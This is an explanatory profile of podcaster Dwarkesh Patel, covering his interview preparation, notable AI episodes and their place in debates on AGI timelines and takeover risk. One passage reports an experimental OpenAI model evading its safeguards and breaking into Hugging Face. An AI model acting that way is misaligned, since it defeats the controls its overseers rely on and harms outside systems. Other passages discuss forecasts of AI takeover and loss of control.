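# Dwarkesh Patel's interviewing method and his influence on AI debate in Silicon Valley

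## Who is Dwarkesh Patel, and why do AI researchers and executives listen to him?

Dwarkesh Patel is an Indian-born podcaster and writer who lives in San Francisco and hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a show of long interviews about artificial intelligence, science and history. He started it in 2020, at 19, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. His guests have included the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind. Journalists routinely describe the podcast as the show that people who build AI models listen to. He also publishes essays on where AI is heading. He and Gavin Leech, his former head of research, turned the interviews into a book, *The Scaling Era* (2025).

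### From The Lunar Society to AI

The show began when Patel sent a cold email to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He described how three of Caplan's books had changed his views on immigration, education and how many children to have. After a friendly exchange, he asked for an interview. Benjamin Wallace told this story in a New York Times profile in April 2026, and *Dwarkesh!* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints a long passage of the profile. Caplan told the newspaper that Patel "wasn't just repeating 10 questions from everyone else". In *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), Shreeda Segan's profile for the magazine of the financial company Mercury, Patel said that Caplan "assumed I had an actual podcast". Patel did not even have a name for one yet.

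He settled on the name The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century club in Birmingham where James Watt, Josiah Wedgwood and other industrialists met monthly to discuss science and invention. The early episodes suited the name. Patel started with George Mason economists and moved on to progress studies (the study of why science and living standards advance) and to why adults should take children more seriously, according to Sophia Brown-Heidenreich's *Between Hype and History* (2026), a review essay on the book in American Affairs.

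Patel recalled in a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had a few hundred listeners around the time he graduated, in December 2021, and that he often came close to quitting to found a start-up. One listener, Anil Varanasi, co-founder of the network company Meter and a former student of Caplan's, asked what six months of full-time work would cost. Patel named $10,000, which he thought was on the high side, and Varanasi sent it. Wallace dates the offer much earlier, to when Patel had only one episode, and Caplan, annotating the profile in Bet On It's *My Dwarkesh Story*, did not remember Varanasi's part at all. Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist and an early guest on Caplan's recommendation, later added a grant from Emergent Ventures, his programme for promising people. A small circle around George Mason's economics department thus kept the show going well before the AI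 industry noticed it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few months, Patel had published interviews with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone; and the investors Marc Andreessen and Nat Friedman. He kept covering other subjects, but AI became the centre of the show. He told Tharin Pillay, in TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), that he considers AI "the most multidisciplinary and intellectually stimulating topic". In his view, thinking about AI means asking what a society made up of different kinds of beings would look like, and every field is relevant to that question.

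A few terms recur in nearly every AI episode. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though speakers draw the line in different places. Patel and Leech say this in a footnote to their book. *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, a review in Arena, picks out the footnote as one of the book's most revealing sentences. Timelines are estimates of when AGI, or another stated level of capability, will arrive. Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model's performance improves as those inputs grow. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems,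 which then do that research faster. It might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human expert in nearly every field. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### The size of the audience

Most published figures for Patel's audience count YouTube subscribers. His channel grew from tens of thousands at the start of 2024 to a million by about October 2025, according to Arena. Kyle Paoletta's *Autonomous agents* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports more than 1.4 million in December 2026. Growth slowed after the first million, to roughly 40 per cent over fourteen months.

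Subscriber counts are a poor guide to influence inside an industry. They leave out people who use audio apps or read the transcripts, and they count someone who runs training at Anthropic the same as any other subscriber. A single episode could also draw many more views than the channel's size would suggest. The channel began 2024 with tens of thousands of subscribers, and the Sutskever interview had passed half a million views by the time Mercury published its profile that year.

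### How good is the evidence that insiders listen?

Press profiles are the weakest evidence, but there are many and they agree. In The New Yorker in March 2024, Andrew Marantz compared the show's place among "the doomer crowd", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, to that of Joe Rogan's podcast among jujitsu enthusiasts. That September TIME put Patel on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and Pillay called his work "vital listening for those working on the technology". The Economist's podcast episode *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) introduces him as "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". Wallace later profiled him in the Times. Pompliano (2026), in *The podcaster letting you eavesdrop on the AI elite*, summarised the profile for newsletter readers as saying that chief executives and researchers treat the podcast as required listening.

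None of these descriptions includes a survey or any other count of who listens, and each new profile could draw on the earlier ones. Paoletta is perhaps the most useful source because he writes as a critic. He describes an insular tech media that distrusts journalists, and he still places Patel among the podcasts "produced by and for the AI insiders".

Praise from technologists is more direct evidence of Patel's standing in the industry, but much of it comes from people connected to the show. Mark Zuckerberg, whose praise TIME mentions, had been a guest that April. Cowen, who called Patel "highly rated but still underrated", was a guest and had given him money. Friedman had been a guest too. Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, cited Patel's essay "Will scaling work?"; he has also been on the show, and Stripe's publishing arm later published the book. Jeff Bezos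 encouraged Patel on Twitter, calling him thoughtful and thought-provoking, as Patel remembers the wording. The most telling remark may be Emmett Shear's recommendation of the scaling essay, because it praised a technical argument and came from someone who had run a frontier lab, OpenAI, for a few days in November 2023.

The time busy people spend with Patel is better evidence of their interest in him than their compliments. Elon Musk talked to him for two hours and 49 minutes in February 2026, according to the *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode list. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of chip maker Nvidia, talked to him for an hour and 43 minutes in April. (Huang has since left the company, and *Is there an opening for Nvidia's competitors* (McNamee, Intagliata and Detrow, 2026) discusses what his departure means for its rivals.) Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of Google's most senior AI engineers,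 talked to him for more than two hours and twenty minutes. Some interviews have lasted more than seven hours.

Even this should be discounted for executives, because they give long interviews elsewhere, and anyone selling chips or models has reason enough to address an audience full of buyers and recruits. Working researchers have less to advertise, and they keep coming back. Sutskever returned in November 2025, when he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom the host jokingly calls his twin brother, returned in August 2026 to discuss how much of the world's computing power OpenAI and Anthropic will end up controlling (*Dylan Patel*, 2026). The same month, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt came on the Dwarkesh Podcast to debate recursive self-improvement. In September, Dwarkesh Patel had John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, debate the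 question with two other researchers, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He wrote that he wanted to hear the details of what is actually happening at the frontier.

The clearest case is the second appearance, in November 2026, of Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. In Patel's summary, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, on the current path, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He gave three public lectures to warn about this urgent risk, and also went on the podcast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, then went through the episode point by point and remarked that Christiano was using it, more than guests usually do, to explain a position and pass on a message. Christiano could presumably have gone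 to many outlets, and he thought this podcast was worth his time even though he believes there may be only a year left.

### Why guests agree to talk

The usual explanation is that Patel asks technical questions that other interviewers do not. Caplan noticed this in the first episode, where the questions came from a close reading of his books. Pompliano says Patel gets access because he masters the material and speaks the insiders' language. The journalist Ashlee Vance, introducing him in Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things*, likes that he "refuses to dumb things down for any audience". Brown-Heidenreich points to Patel's computer science degree, which lets him press guests on how models behave and where the theory has gaps. He also often spends a week or more preparing. The Dean and Shazeer episode includes a chapter on what is missing from distillation (training a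 small model on the output of a larger one) and another on debugging at scale. This appeals to researchers because they can start the conversation where they would with a colleague, without first explaining what a neural network is.

At the end of "Will scaling work?", Patel also noted that podcasting was his day job, and that confidentiality or the value of their time kept better-qualified people from writing a better essay. His interviews fill that gap. Lab employees know more than he does but can publish less of it. An interview takes them an afternoon, and they can decide as they go what to leave out.

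A second explanation is that Patel rarely raises hot-button issues, even with founders who get heavy news coverage. Brown-Heidenreich argues in American Affairs that this has built the trust that lets guests think out loud. Paoletta describes the same habit less favorably. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI database. Lawmakers from both parties called for investigations and legal action. Patel recorded a monologue on the mechanics of the attack. In it, he compared the AI agents turning an internal system into a message board to Philip II of Macedon assembling the army that his son Alexander would lead into Persia.

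Patel seems to skip scandal and personality but to argue at length about policies that affect how AI develops. Going by its timestamps, the Huang interview spends about 37 of its 103 minutes on whether to sell AI chips to China, one of the most contested questions in American AI policy. Patel has argued in writing for export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

Brown-Heidenreich describes the San Francisco AI scene as a small town. Many of its researchers and executives took the same degrees, worked at the same companies or met at the same house parties, and many live within a few miles of each other. They share news in conversation, Signal chats, shared documents and informal blogs, and in recent years through Patel's podcast. A researcher who explains an idea on the show reaches former colleagues, competitors and people they may want to hire. Those people listen because the guest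 often works at a lab they want to know more about. This shared audience probably explains much of the show's appeal, and a rival host who learned to ask equally good questions would still lack it.

It helps that Patel has never worked for an AI lab, so he has no employer's line to follow, although his show has sponsors that sell AI products. He also takes the prospect of transformative AI as seriously as his guests do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he defended his expectation of superintelligence by 2030, which he called "a wild claim". He had spent the previous year and a half arguing that today's models are less useful at work because they lack basic abilities to learn. Guests who believe AGI is near don't have to start by justifying the subject, but they can still expect him to challenge their views.

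The draw for guests from outside AI is simpler, and it is publicity. Sarah Paine was a little-known historian at the US Naval War College when she first came on. Patel told Segan that the college's president called the interview the biggest media event in the college's history. Paine returned in December 2025 for an episode on why Russia lost the Cold War.

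## How does he choose guests, prepare and run an interview?

Patel said in *AMA*, a 2025 question-and-answer episode, that he chooses guests mainly by whether he wants to spend one to two weeks preparing for them. Preparing means reading everything they have written, going through every interview they have recorded and talking to other people about their research. Influential people often ask to come on the show, and he declines more often than he accepts. "The research is my life", he explained, so he thinks less about the hour with the guest than about the two weeks before it.

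He also thinks famous guests do little for the size of his audience. His most popular guest by far is Paine, the naval historian. Patel joked that, adjusted for viewing time, he hosts the Sarah Paine Podcast and occasionally talks about AI. David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA, comes second, ahead of Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Zuckerberg. The heads of the AI labs rank lower still, behind some of the researchers.

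He gave this ranking from memory and without figures. Paine had also appeared in several episodes by then, and in June 2025 Patel was advertising six more lectures by "my most popular guest, 4 times over". He named the two scholars who did best but none whose episodes did poorly, and he admits that he can't predict who the next Paine will be. Famous guests also help the podcast financially. He first saw it as a viable business while selling advertising for a Zuckerberg episode, when he realised that he could afford a full-time editor.

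### Learning the subject

In *How I prep for interviews*, an essay Mercury published in March, Patel (2026) says he usually prepares for about a week. When the guest is a historian or a scientist, the work is slow but obvious. He looks at the guest's CV, reads their books and papers, and writes down questions as he goes. If the guest has colleagues, he also tries to talk to them.

Many of his AI interviews cover subjects that have no textbook, so he first has to work out what to read. He couldn't draw up a reading list for his interview with Sutskever because he didn't know what Safe Superintelligence was working on, and the interview would have been less interesting if he had known. To discuss Musk's plans for data centres in orbit, he had to build spreadsheet models and read papers on radiators and sun-synchronous orbits.

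Patel spends much of each day confused, and he asks a language model questions such as "Why is that?" and "What do I read about that?" In a 2024 interview with Dan Shipper for the newsletter company Every, he said he began by loading books and papers from the guest's field into Claude, Anthropic's model. He then tested his doubts on it to learn whether he had "found a blind spot in their thinking" or had simply misunderstood. If Claude had no good answer to a question, he took that as a reason to ask his guest, Reich. This was a rough filter, because a 2024 model could fail on a question that any specialist would have found easy. The same failure by one of today's models would be stronger evidence that the question was worth asking.

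In the essay, Patel calls it "kind of tragic" how little he now knows about the subjects of some old interviews, compared with what he knew when he recorded them. To retain more, he uses spaced repetition, reviewing flashcards at growing intervals. He started after interviewing the researcher Andy Matuschak, whom he also filmed thinking aloud while studying a quantum physics textbook. He pasted Matuschak's advice on writing good cards into Claude, had it write them, and reviews them in a program called Mochi. He regrets the episodes he made without cards, and compares working without them to being a general who takes a hill, retreats and has to climb it again the next day. He said in the 2025 episode, however, that the main benefit comes during preparation itself.

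Once he knows enough, he writes down a provisional opinion, which he calls a "hot take". He publishes some of these and explains others to a friend, which forces him to work out how the evidence fits together. He learns the most by building what he is studying. For example, before talking to an AI researcher, he can code an algorithm he needs to understand. In other fields he uses a blog post or a spreadsheet, which he considers less effective.

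By 2026 he had moved from coding known algorithms to paying for experiments. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, investigated what had improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and training data from a 2019 set of about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to the much larger and better-filtered sets of 2025. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures, although the write-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast site warns against concluding that the work on models mattered much less. Patel said the computing cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps $100,000, and joked that he hoped it was worth it just to make one comment in reply to a critic.

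Patel also talks to researchers to learn what he can't get from reading and coding. In the 2025 episode with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who are his friends and have also been guests, he told them that they share a group chat and often meet, and that "all the output from the podcast" comes from them and a couple of other people who give him ideas. "All" is surely too strong, since he was being generous to two friends on air. Later in the episode he said more soberly that the show is good enough to get him meetings with knowledgeable people, and that what they teach him improves the next episode. One blog post about China got him a network of China contacts in the same way.

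*Dwarkesh Patel dinner party* (Liu, 2025) gives an outsider's glimpse of one such meeting, an evening Patel organised in San Francisco. One guest remarked that the administration probably didn't know what weights are, and another replied that it knew a lot about biases. (Weights and biases are a neural network's parameters.) At evenings like this, Patel can hear what puzzles researchers well before they publish anything about it.

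### The gap he found before meeting Richard Sutton

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. After days of reading, Patel realized he didn't understand how a reward could change a neural network in the first place.

In ordinary deep learning, the training data contains the right answer. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and backpropagation works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the loss. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, such as a game or a software test. The network contains no formula for the reward, so backpropagation can't trace the reward back to a given weight.

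The policy-gradient method, one of the techniques Sutton helped to invent, gets around this by never differentiating the reward. The network does compute the probability of each action it might take, and backpropagation can find how every weight affects that probability. The method multiplies this gradient by the reward:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

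A little calculus justifies the rule. Expected reward is each action's probability times its reward, summed over all possible actions. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So the gradient of expected reward is the reward times the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the actions the network takes. Each attempt gives one noisy estimate of that average.

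Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.2. It computes a score, called a logit, for each answer, and the right answer's logit is lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The network picks the right answer and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the right answer's logit and −0.8 for the other. With a step size of 0.5, the right logit rises by 0.4 and the wrong one falls by 0.4. The gap shrinks to about 0.59, and the probability of the right answer rises to 1/(1 + e^0.59), or about 0.36. In a full network, backpropagation carries these gradients back to the weights that produced the logits.

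Had the network picked the wrong answer, it would have received no reward and learned nothing, and at these odds that happens four times out of five. A supervised learner, which sees the right answer, would make exactly the same step on every attempt. (Practical versions often subtract an average reward, so that wrong answers move the weights too.)

Someone who has worked through the technical material can ask whether a reward carries enough information for all the learning people expect from it, as Patel did about 29 minutes into the interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that a person in a new job picks up what the clients like, how the company works and much else, and asked whether temporal-difference learning has enough bandwidth for that. Sutton's method reinforces intermediate steps, such as taking a chess piece, when they raise the predicted chance of eventual success.

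Sutton first talked about how the world is too large to teach a system everything in advance. Patel tried twice more, asking "How many bits per second is a human picking up". Sutton finally restated Patel's question for him, saying that the reward seems too small to do all the learning. "We don't just learn from the reward," he answered. "We learn from all the data." Patel asked what process captures that data. Sutton described the parts of an agent, including a model of what its actions lead to, which the agent learns mostly from what it senses and only in small part from reward.

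Patel worded the question clumsily, but he knew what was missing from the first reply and got it on the third try. He doesn't say in his essay that the gap he found while reading led to this question, but the two are close enough that it probably did.

He returned to the subject in a later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, which gives formulas for how much a model can learn from one sample when it has a probability p of being right. Seeing the correct answer gives it −log p bits, while finding out only whether it was right gives at most −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) bits. At p = 0.2, the two amounts are 2.3 and 0.7 bits. For an untrained model with one chance in 100,000 of being right, they are 16.6 bits and less than 0.0002. Patel ends close to Sutton's answer, writing that an entrepreneur on her second company learned very little from whether the first one succeeded and a great deal from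 what she observed while running it.

Researchers were puzzling over the same thing. In his blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge noted that a model may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. Two months later he appeared on Patel's panel, which included a chapter on why reinforcement learning works so well.

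### In the room

Patel says the podcast has trained him not to make assertions himself. He invites the guest to make a point, then pushes back or asks for clarification. He also says he gets bored quickly and has no patience for vague points, so he asks specific questions.

The Sutton transcript only half fits this description. When Sutton asked him to agree that language models have no goals, Patel said that they have one, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't change the world. Patel quickly conceded that it wasn't a goal about the external world to get to what he called the bigger question, which was why it was unproductive to add reinforcement learning to language models when they had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But he also made plenty of assertions, for instance that children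 learn by imitation and that language models have the best world models in AI. Sutton thinks language models are a dead end, and there was no other guest to defend them, so Patel had to do it himself.

Patel also used other people's arguments in his interview with Sutton. His friend Toby Ord supplied a question about whether reinforcement learning can teach only one thing at a time. Patel took an objection about imitation from an earlier guest, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and that people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this, but called it a small thing on top of trial and error. When Sutton remarked that they weren't arguing, only sharing different ways of thinking, Patel said, "I think argument is useful."

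Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who was among the first to see how far scaling would take language models, is one of the few guests to describe being interviewed by Patel at length. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he writes that he had met Patel at a private conference and liked him, and that Patel "prepared thoroughly" before they talked for several hours in August 2024. Branwen is hardly a neutral witness, since an appeal at the end of the episode later brought him a six-figure sum in donations.

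The transcript partly supports his praise. Branwen proposed that intelligence is just a search over a great many small programs. Patel objected that his smart friends seem to have more general ability, not more special tricks. Branwen replied that they have more computing power for the search. Patel then asked whether this made it more surprising that intelligence took so long to evolve. Branwen thought not, because genes can hard-wire a small program and spare an animal the effort of learning it. Patel got this new argument from Branwen by assuming the theory was true and asking what else would follow.

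### Panels and debates

In 2026 Patel began to leave more of the arguing to his guests. He opened the September panel with Millidge, Schulman and O'Neill by calling them friends he learns a lot from and noting that they can speak on the record because they work at fairly open companies. He then asked them to imagine 2036 without superintelligence and name the most likely technical reason, leaving out wars and bans. All three think a fast takeoff is plausible, so they had to start with the best case against it, and each gave a different one. In a one-on-one interview, Patel would have had to think of those objections himself.

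In November he brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast AI 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, admits that he expected a debate and that they agreed on much more than he had thought. He asked Erdil why superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, then asked Kokotajlo why his estimate was so much higher than Erdil's. This gets to the disagreement quickly if the host states each position correctly. Patel had introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he expects humans to lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially, which isn't the same as everyone being dead.

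Patel also still does long interviews with one person. In October he interviewed Robert Caro, the 91-year-old biographer of Lyndon Johnson (Patel, 2026, *Robert Caro*). He had named Caro's Johnson books as his favourite history the year before, so he chose a guest whose work he had wanted to read anyway.

### From recording to publication

Listeners hear an edited conversation. Patel and Branwen rearranged some of the questions, cut padding and added links, and their transcript still ran to more than 15,000 words. Branwen had agreed only to a text interview, but Patel wanted a video. After trying voice actors and synthetic voices, Patel re-enacted the interview with his friend Chris Painter and covered Painter with an animated avatar. Quite a few viewers mistook Painter's voice for an AI's and complained that it sounded robotic.

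Patel found some of his editors through a competition to make clips from the show. In 2025 his team included a former farmer in Argentina and a first-year mathematics student in Sri Lanka. He now also uses AI tools. In an advertisement for one of them, Grok Bot, he says that it matches his notes on a rough cut to the right moments in the transcript, suggests edits and sends him candidate clips, which he reviews on his phone. The podcast is known for conversations that last for hours, but Patel estimated in 2025 that at least half of its growth had come from YouTube Shorts, the site's format for very short videos.

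## How did his episodes become reference points in the debates on timelines and scaling?

Patel publishes transcripts of his AI interviews, so anyone who wants to argue with an episode has the full text. The transcripts are divided into timestamped chapters, and many of the chapter titles are claims. *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel's October 2025 interview with a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, has chapters titled "RL is terrible" (RL is reinforcement learning) and "AGI will blend into 2% GDP growth". Mowshowitz kept these titles as headings in his commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because they let readers find the passages easily in the transcript. People who read the commentary first therefore met Karpathy's views under labels that Patel had written. Mowshowitz also noticed that one label was slightly misplaced, since the 2 per cent figure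 doesn't come up until the next chapter.

Once an episode has drawn commentary, writers link to it instead of setting out its argument again. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) links to the podcast for both sides of the debate. He cites Greenblatt's episode for the claim that AI will soon speed up its own development, Christiano's for the claim that superintelligence will quickly follow, and an older episode with Ege Erdil as an example of responsible scepticism.

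A link like this shows that an episode is convenient to cite. Showing that it changed the argument is harder, because many of Patel's guests had already published the views they explained to him.

### Aschenbrenner, Sutton and Karpathy

On 4 June 2024 Patel released a four-and-a-half-hour conversation with his friend Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI and was starting an investment firm. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), Aschenbrenner mainly argued that AGI could arrive in 2027. He expected part of the progress to come from scaling, with computing clusters that would eventually cost a trillion dollars, and the rest from "unhobbling", his word for removing the limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

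The episode followed Aschenbrenner's new essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Its boldest estimates are in part II, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expected that by the time AGI arrived, there would be enough chips to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards to run them at ten times human speed or more. By comparison, a leading lab had a few hundred researchers when he wrote.

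Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that Patel and Aschenbrenner talked more about the consequences of AGI than about whether it was coming soon, so Mowshowitz accepted the forecast for the sake of discussion. The episode gave Aschenbrenner's essays a larger audience but did little to test their predicted date for AGI. Patel doesn't seem to have been persuaded, since a year later he published an essay on why AGI was further off.

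It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's date, with 2027 still a few weeks away, but large teams of AI agents now exist. In September 2026 OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and they solved it in 88 hours, as Patel (2026) notes in *Noam Brown*, an interview with one of the company's researchers. That team was one ten-thousandth the size of the workforce Aschenbrenner imagined, though OpenAI was surely running many other agents at the same time.

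Sutton's interview came out on 26 September 2025. In the introduction, Patel made the strongest case he could that large language models are a dead end. According to this argument, a model can't learn on the job, however large it gets, so AI will need a new architecture for continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has ended, as a human employee does. An agent with that ability would need no separate training phase and would make the current approach obsolete.

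Patel had made a similar complaint in June, so Sutton, a Turing Award winner, added authority to an existing argument. But the interview also started a new argument. Karpathy wrote a response to it and defended that response on the podcast three weeks later. He thinks animals are a poor model for AI because evolution builds so much into them. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth. Companies instead train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet, which Karpathy thinks makes the models more like ghosts than animals.

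Patel had spent an hour arguing against Sutton in September, but now he took Sutton's side. He said that evolution gives animals an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy told him he was right to push back. Karpathy thinks pretraining supplies both the knowledge and the ability to learn, and that models might do better with less of the knowledge. Of the guest episodes discussed here, Sutton's has the best claim to have changed the argument, because Karpathy was answering it and Patel had kept thinking about it.

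Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the site of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. That estimate sounds more generous than "dead end" but could be consistent with it, since a method might supply a quarter of intelligence without ever leading to the rest.

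Karpathy's episode, published on 17 October 2025, began with his earlier prediction that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He thinks of an agent as something like an employee or an intern. The agents of 2025 weren't intelligent enough for that, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix. Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year, or fifty. Karpathy said that he had watched people make predictions for some 15 years and that the problems looked difficult but solvable. He added, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

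The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he heard Karpathy's interview. In his blog post *Andrej Karpathy*, Willison (2025) pointed out that he and Karpathy defined "agent" differently, which explained some of their disagreement. Three days later, Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away". The article presented Karpathy's rough average as a minimum and didn't mention that the number came from intuition.

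Roytburg also collected reactions from X. Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a prediction-market company, wrote that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. John Coogan, host of the technology podcast TBPN, connected the interview with Sutton's remark and wrote that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". Karpathy protested on X that ten years should count as a very bullish timeline. The episode probably affected people's mood about AI more than the reasons behind their views.

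Later developments didn't fit the mood. Williams notes that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024, an eight- to sixteenfold increase per year. AI systems still don't meet Karpathy's stricter standard, at least for the jobs Patel needs done. In November 2026, Patel remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't be his video editor.

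### Dates in The Scaling Era

Patel and Leech had gathered many earlier predictions in *The Scaling Era*, which arranges excerpts from the interviews by question. On why scaling laws hold, for instance, it quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says "we still don't know", and then his co-founder Jared Kaplan. The last and shortest of its main chapters collects answers on when AGI will arrive. They range from 2025 to 2040, and some guests decline to answer. Brown-Heidenreich, in American Affairs, calls the comparison clarifying because nearly everyone in this group talks in years rather than generations.

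I would trust the chapter less as a set of forecasts. The guests spoke at different times and define AGI differently, so two people who gave dates five years apart may hold the same opinion. Some prominent doubters are also missing. The chapter is more useful as a record of what insiders were willing to commit to in public before anyone knew the answer, and the earliest of its dates has already passed.

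### The forecasts of November 2026

Patel's second interview with Christiano, *Paul Christiano* (2026), appeared on 16 November. Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough. Otherwise, he fears, a rival could steal the models or the methods and race ahead just when the labs need to slow down for safety. Constantin (2026) reported on the interview the next day in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In his commentary of 20 November, Mowshowitz observed that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

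Christiano had made his warning public before his episode with Patel came out, and it reached the press without the podcast. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". On 10 November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die. Gibbs (2026) reported this in Newsweek the next day, in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. On the day the episode came out, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) still drew on the lectures and not on the podcast. The episode did give Christiano 99 minutes to explain himself, and it gave reporters some new figures.

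In the lectures, Christiano gave even odds of an AI takeover if companies build AI as fast as they can. He also gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Within about a week, counting the 10 per cent and the one in three from the podcast, he had given probabilities for four different events. Someone who saw them in separate headlines could easily think he kept changing his mind.

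Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, instead attributes the many shortened timelines that month to a report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had spent three months inside Anthropic. He lists Christiano and Patel among those who revised their views, and complains that many people should have done so months earlier. The dates don't quite fit for Christiano, who published his September statement two months before the report. Even so, much of what people credited to podcasts in November had a common source in METR's findings and the labs' results.

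Eleven days after the Christiano episode, Patel released the discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Patel's summary puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert at about 20 per cent for Erdil and more than 50 per cent for Kokotajlo. Erdil himself was a little more cautious, saying 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, which is a lower range for a longer period.

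Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AIs get so much better at using a fixed stock of chips and real-world data that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in it. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data the models need, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

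Christiano's one in three covers a single year. If the same chance held for three years in a row, it would come to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent, so he seems closer to Kokotajlo than to Erdil. (This is rough, because Christiano's estimate assumes that nobody slows down, and the yearly chance could rise or fall.)

Patel got Kokotajlo and Erdil to give odds on roughly the same event, which makes their views much easier to compare than two separate interviews would. Both agreed that even the lower figure is high enough to need a serious plan. They also made predictions for 2027 that listeners can check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both men's positions were already known, Kokotajlo's from AI 2027 and Erdil's from the earlier episode with Patel. Jane Street,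 a trading firm that sponsors the show, had also advertised an October panel with both of them.

### Patel's own timelines

Patel also argues about timelines under his own name. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on 2 June 2025, he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, find clips and help him write essays, and the experience had lengthened his timelines. He thought big companies were holding back because it was hard to get ordinary human work out of these models, not because their managers were stodgy. While promoting the book, he gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast.

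In May 2026, Patel told the podcast TRIGGERnometry that he was a sceptic by Silicon Valley's standards. When others expected the singularity at any moment, he would say five or ten years. He admitted that progress had been pretty fast even for him. By 13 November, he expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought it plausible in 2027, as he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He says he changed his mind over about three months, while watching AI's progress and debating the question on and off his podcast. This is the clearest change of mind anyone has linked to the 2026 episodes.

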